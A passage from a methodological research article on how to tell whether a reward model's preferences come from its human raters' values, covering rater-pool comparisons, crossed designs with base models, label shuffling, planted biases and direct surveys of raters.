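Oh and colleagues also tried to isolate what was distinctive about each country by training only on labels that contradicted the original reward model. OpenAssistant's accuracy on all of a country's labels then fell to 47%, below chance. Contradictory labels need not be culturally distinctive, because some are mistakes that any group of raters would make. Oh and colleagues caution against treating contradictory labels as authentic cultural values.

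Another method gave less weight to the labels that contradicted the original model most strongly. On international survey questions, it raised OpenAssistant's similarity to public opinion from 83% to 93% for Chile, from 84% to 93% for Mexico and from 83% to 92% for Canada, but not for Australia. These gains are much larger than any in the experiment with neutral conversations. However, the final figures for Chile, Mexico and Canada are nearly the same, which could happen if training had only moved the scores for different answers closer together. Comparing each model with the other countries' opinions would also help to test this possibility.

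PRISM has another weakness for this purpose, which the five-country dataset shares. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that in both, the people who label the answers also write the prompts. A model trained on Chileans' labels may therefore differ from one trained on Canadians' labels because the two groups asked about different things.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by drawing every rater's items from the same set of responses to prompts about gender. Its 1,095 raters, in the US and Germany, scored the responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of the women called a response toxic, about 45% of the men would. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional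 awareness were 27% above liberals', and Black raters' odds were 44% above white raters'.

The researchers then trained chatbots from seven base models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and had GPT-4o-mini score the chatbots' answers from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference between the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 (p = 0.002) |
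| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 (p = 0.010) |
| White raters minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 (p = 0.001) |

These results are the clearest sign here that a difference between groups of raters can persist after training. The effects were also limited to the trait that was rated. Chatbots trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness, and those trained on the other groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ in toxicity.

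The differences may still come from how strictly each group rated instead of what it values. In each comparison, the group that rated the original responses more favourably produced the chatbot with the worse result. Conservatives, for example, might want emotional awareness as much as liberals do but see it in more answers. The study used seven base models, but they all learned from the same sample of people, so their agreement doesn't show that a new sample would give the same result.

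The way ratings were processed had effects at least as large as differences between groups of raters. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 from the untrained chatbots' level, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. The 0.084 gap is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. If two companies combined their raters' judgments differently, someone comparing the resulting models could easily mistake the effect for a difference between the raters.

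### From a pool to one rater

Even an accurate description of a pool's overall preferences wouldn't describe its individual raters. In the pool with two opposed camps, no rater chooses A 62% of the time, and a researcher who assumed that each rater leaned towards A would misjudge three in ten of them. Statisticians call this kind of mistake the ecological fallacy.

Knowing a rater's demographic group helps only a little in inferring her values. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity among raters from the same group at 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Oh and colleagues warn that countries are not monolithic. Inferring a rater's group from her answers is just as hard. If 40% of a pool is Southern, and 55% of the Southerners and 50% of the others favour some answer, then learning that a rater chose it raises the chance that she is Southern from 40% to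 42%.

A rater's own choices are more informative if the researcher knows what kind of pool she came from. If the pool has the two camps, a single choice of A raises the chance that she belongs to the larger camp from 70% to 90%. If everyone has the same mild preference, her choice doesn't distinguish her from the others. The reward model's scores for A and B don't differ between the two pools.

Methods that describe individuals therefore need labels linked to each person. Movva and colleagues needed such links to estimate how raters differed in their preference for lists. *PEBS* (2026) starts with one reward model trained on pooled PRISM data, then uses each rater's own scores to fit a separate adjustment for that person. It covers 1,394 raters, all of whom had given at least six scores.

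Memorisation allows a narrow exception. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models that gave some choices a high probability only if those choices had been in the training data. Someone with the exact pair of answers and comparable models trained without it might be able to infer which answer the rater chose. The scores would not identify the rater, and a single choice could have come from her values, her instructions, a mistaken belief or a careless click.

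## What experiment would separate the raters' values from other causes?

To attribute a reward model's preference to its raters, a researcher has to change the raters and keep everything else the same. The published experiments come close to this. Kumar and colleagues trained reward models from seven base models on several datasets, but the datasets differed in both their texts and their raters. Ali and colleagues drew every rater's items from one set of responses and used seven base models, but they trained chatbots rather than reward models, and each response had only about three raters.

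A stronger design would have two or more rater pools label the same pairs under the same instructions. The researcher would then train reward models on each pool's labels, starting from several base models, and give every reward model the same probe.

### Crossing rater pools with base models

Suppose pool A consists of nurses and pool B of accountants, and the researcher wants to know whether the nurses care more about sympathy. The probe compares two versions of each answer, one that opens with a sympathetic sentence and one that opens with a neutral sentence of equal length. The table gives the average advantage of the sympathetic version. All the numbers are invented.

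| Labels from | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A (nurses) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pool B (accountants) | 0.5 | −0.3 |

If $d_{A1}$ is the result for pool A on the first base model, and so on, the two effects are

$$\text{pool effect} = \frac{(d_{A1}-d_{B1})+(d_{A2}-d_{B2})}{2} = 0.4, \qquad \text{base effect} = \frac{(d_{A1}-d_{A2})+(d_{B1}-d_{B2})}{2} = 0.8$$

The base model therefore matters twice as much as the raters. Someone who saw only the accountants' model on the first base (0.5) and the nurses' model on the second (0.1) would wrongly conclude that accountants care more about sympathy. Anyone who compares two companies' finished reward models could make the same mistake.

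The experiment shows that the pools differ, but not whether either pool likes sympathy. The accountants' reward models predict that accountants would choose the sympathetic version 62% of the time with one base model and 43% with the other. Averaging the two wouldn't tell us whether accountants like sympathy, because adding a third base model could raise or lower the average.

In this example, the nurses' labels add 0.4 on both base models. If they added 0.8 on one and nothing on the other, the average would still be 0.4, but the researcher would have to explain why the effect depended on the base model before attributing it to the nurses.

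### Other differences between the pools

Even if each base model is trained separately on each pool's labels, the pools may still differ in how consistently they judge. Suppose both pools value sympathy equally, but the accountants' choices are twice as noisy. The nurses' labels might then add 0.8 to a model's score gap and the accountants' labels 0.4. If the two base models contribute 0.1 and −0.7, the totals match the four numbers in the table.

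If the accountants' models also penalise factual errors less, noise is a likely explanation. The effect of noise can vary between base models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap in a reward model built on DeBERTa, but it took about 33% to halve the gap in one built on Gemma. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so two pools' models can be about equally accurate and still have score gaps of different sizes.

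Working conditions may also differ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the same person may judge differently under strain, for example after hours of reviewing disturbing material. If $p_s$ is the chance that raters in state $s$ choose a response, the labels reflect the average over all the states they were in:

$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_s[p_s]$$

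Suppose rested raters in both pools choose the sympathetic answer half the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If half of the nurses' labels come from strained raters and none of the accountants' do, the nurses choose sympathy 60% of the time and the accountants 50%. That is a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, enough to produce the whole pool effect even if the pools have the same values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test, and most of the public evidence of strain concerns content moderators, not people who compare chatbot answers. But matching the pools' hours, breaks and earlier tasks is a simple precaution.

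The instructions and the rating scale have to match too. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a rule for judging routes in their driving game, the training changed both people's choices and the reward functions that an algorithm learned from those choices. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point toxicity ratings lowered chatbots' toxicity by 0.044 more than training on the same ratings in a yes-or-no format. That difference is larger than the one between chatbots trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's.

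Even with all this matched, the pools may differ in age, sex and income as well as occupation, so the experiment can show that these nurses' labels caused the effect, but not that their occupation did.

### How many models and how many raters?

If only one model were trained for each cell of the table, differences between cells could be due to chance. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers measured how much chance matters. They trained five base models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each, again changing only the seed. On new pairs like those in the preference data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds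 each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

Probe texts are usually even less like the training pairs, so agreement on a standard test is weak evidence of agreement on a probe. Some variation remains even when the base model is identical. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a frozen copy of Gemma and differed only in a small output layer trained on the same data. The models still varied substantially in the gap between their scores for accepted and rejected responses.

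Suppose the researcher trains five models per cell, 20 in all, and results within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the pool effect is then $0.2\sqrt{1/10+1/10}$, or 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.59. This interval accounts only for random variation between training runs. Every nurse model learned from the same nurses, and different nurses might have given different labels.

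The researcher can answer the more useful question with the same 20 models by splitting each pool into five groups of raters and training one model per group on each base. Each group's result is the average of its two models. If these averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 within a pool, the standard error is $0.3\sqrt{1/5+1/5}$, or 0.19. The interval then runs from −0.04 to 0.84, so the result that seemed solid is now compatible with zero. Fixing this requires more raters rather than more seeds.

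### Shuffled labels

The researcher can check whether chance explains the gap between pools by shuffling the pool labels among the groups of raters. This preserves everyone's preferences but breaks their link to occupation. With ten groups, there are 252 ways to label five of them as nurses. The models are already trained, so the researcher only has to recalculate the pool effect for each labeling. If few of the 252 produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

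*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a similar test with language models. The researchers weighted human-written answers by how much people had preferred them, then shuffled the weights among answers to the same prompt. In each of four combinations of model and dataset, the real weights strengthened the model's preference for the favoured answers more than any of ten shuffles did. In one combination this would happen by chance one time in 11, so ten shuffles are too few for a firm result, but the same outcome in all four is much more convincing.

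The researcher can instead shuffle which response in each pair counts as preferred. This removes the raters' preferences, so the pool effect should disappear, but the probe may still show a preference in each model. When Wu swapped half of the labels, accuracy fell to chance and the average score gap fell to about zero, but longer responses still tended to score higher. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on entirely random labels averaged 53% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, but its accuracy on the test's four parts ranged from 44% to 67%. An auditor who saw only the 67% could easily have attributed to the raters a preference that none of them expressed.

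### Planting a bias of known size

Shuffling shows whether the method finds preferences that aren't there. To learn whether it finds real ones, the researcher can plant a preference in the labels and try to recover it.

Suppose 1,000 of the training pairs contain one sympathetic and one unsympathetic answer, and raters chose the sympathetic one in 500. Relabelling 100 of the others raises the rate to 60%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. If the probe result rises by only 0.2, the audit recovers about half of a preference of this kind. An observed pool effect of 0.4 might then reflect a difference of about 0.8 in the labels. The researcher should plant biases of several sizes, in both directions and on each base model. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with images, equal and opposite labels moved the scores by very different amounts.

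The most systematic published test of this kind used language models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which the share of one group's answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. After training three base models on each set, they measured

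$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's answer. A model that reproduced a 70/30 mixture exactly would score 0.7.

On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. On questions that the training had not covered, they moved in the same direction but by less, and hardly moved any further beyond a 70/30 mixture. The same method would therefore overstate the imbalance on reworded questions and tend to understate it on new ones. The training method affected the overshoot more than the base model or the pair of groups did. Liu and colleagues trained models to answer multiple-choice questions, so their numbers don't apply to reward models, but inferences from reward models probably need calibration too.

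A chatbot trained on the labels is a poor substitute for the reward model in such a test. *Value Drifts* (2025) compares two common training methods, PPO and DPO, on artificial preference pairs whose answers took clearly different stances. PPO, which relies on a separate reward model, left the chatbot's stances almost unchanged. DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, strengthened the stance favored by the labels when the chatbot already leaned that way, and otherwise moved the chatbot partway toward it. A researcher who examined only the PPO chatbot might have concluded that the labels contained no preference.

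Researchers can also plant a feature in the texts. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to a chosen share of training responses, such as 40%. This controls how often the feature appears, but to plant a preference of known size, the researcher must also control how often the response with the phrase is labeled as preferred.

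Another recovery test looks for the altered labels themselves. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour flattering or overly agreeable ones. They then used an influence function to estimate how much each training pair contributed to a model's errors on separate pairs where the better answer was short or free of flattery. This method ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery.

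Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. This connects a reward model's behaviour to particular human choices, which a probe alone can't do. But the researcher has to know which bias to look for to choose the separate examples, and a reviewer's disagreement with a label doesn't show why the rater chose it.

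### Features the raters never judged

The researcher should also probe a feature that never differed between the training responses. If every response used American spelling, neither pool of raters can have expressed a preference for British spelling. If the nurses' models still reward British spelling by 0.3 more than the accountants' models do, a gap of 0.4 for sympathy would be much weaker evidence that the two pools' values differ.

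The expected result is close to zero only if the feature is unrelated to what the raters judged, because models can extend a preference to new material, as Liu and colleagues' results on uncovered questions show. A more demanding check is to remove every training pair whose answers differ in sympathy and retrain the models. If the pool effect stays near 0.4, the models must have learned it from something else, such as a preference for longer or less formal answers.

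### Testing the raters on the probe

The most direct control is to give the probe texts to the original raters, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with outside judges. Suppose the nurses choose the sympathetic version 62% of the time and the accountants 52%. These rates correspond to gaps of 0.49 and 0.08, a difference of 0.41, which is in line with the reward models. They also show that neither pool dislikes sympathy, which the crossed design could not establish. If both pools chose the sympathetic version equally often, the models' pool effect would have to come from something other than a difference in how the raters respond to these texts.

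Raters who see two answers that differ in only one sentence may guess the experiment's purpose. To hide the purpose, the researcher can borrow from the hiring audit and show each rater only one version, chosen at random, next to an unrelated third answer. The effect of sympathy is the difference in how often raters prefer each version to the third answer.

Asking raters to explain their choices is less reliable. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers. In 200 cases, Wu secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants failed to report the switch 91% of the time. One praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side at that point, which made the switch easier to miss, but a plausible explanation is still weak evidence of what led to a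 choice.

### From a score to a value

Each claim in the table needs the evidence in its own row as well as the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | Additional evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This model scores X above Y | Both responses answer the same prompt |
| This model rewards the feature | Many matched texts, placebo edits and several versions of the signal |
| The preference training contributed to this | Models trained from the same base on other labels, with several seeds |
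| Pool A's labels favour the feature more than pool B's | The crossed design, with shuffled labels, a planted bias and a check for noise |
| Pool A's raters choose the feature more often, other things equal | The original raters' choices between the probe texts |
| Pool A's raters hold this value more strongly | Choices that stay the same when the researcher varies the wording, the instructions and the raters' beliefs |

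Reber and colleagues designed their double rewrite to support the second claim. Kumar and colleagues' results support the third. Ali and colleagues came closest to supporting the fourth, but they used chatbots and did not rule out differences in strictness.

The last two rows of the table compare pools of raters. A researcher who claims only that these raters hold this value doesn't need a second pool, or even a reward model, because the raters' choices in the direct test and the consistency checks provide the evidence.

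### When only one finished model is available

A researcher can establish the first two claims with a single finished reward model. That is enough to warn a developer that a chatbot trained on the model's scores may learn to avoid a dialect.

If the base model is public, other reward models built on it provide a partial comparison. If they lack the preference, it probably came from this model's own training, but the cause could be the labels, the choice of responses or the training method. The preference may also come from another language model rather than from people. Liu and colleagues found that smaller models trained on language models' answers acquired those models' opinions, although none of the answers were to explicit opinion questions. Even when the preference does come from people, developers rarely document their raters, so a researcher often can't say which people a claim would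 apply to.

When the labels are available, it is usually better to analyse them directly and use the trained model only to find which patterns in them affected its scores. If the paired responses almost never differ in the feature of interest, the researcher has to ask people instead.

A survey of matched choices is also better when the researcher has only a few questions and can reach the raters. The crossed design needs tens of thousands of labels and at least 20 trained models to study sympathy indirectly. In the survey, a thousand choices from each pool would measure the difference between 62% and 52% to within about four percentage points, if the choices were independent. Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000 in total to rate five responses each.

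If the original raters are anonymous or no longer available, the researcher can survey people with similar backgrounds, but the result has the same limits as any other comparison with outside judges.
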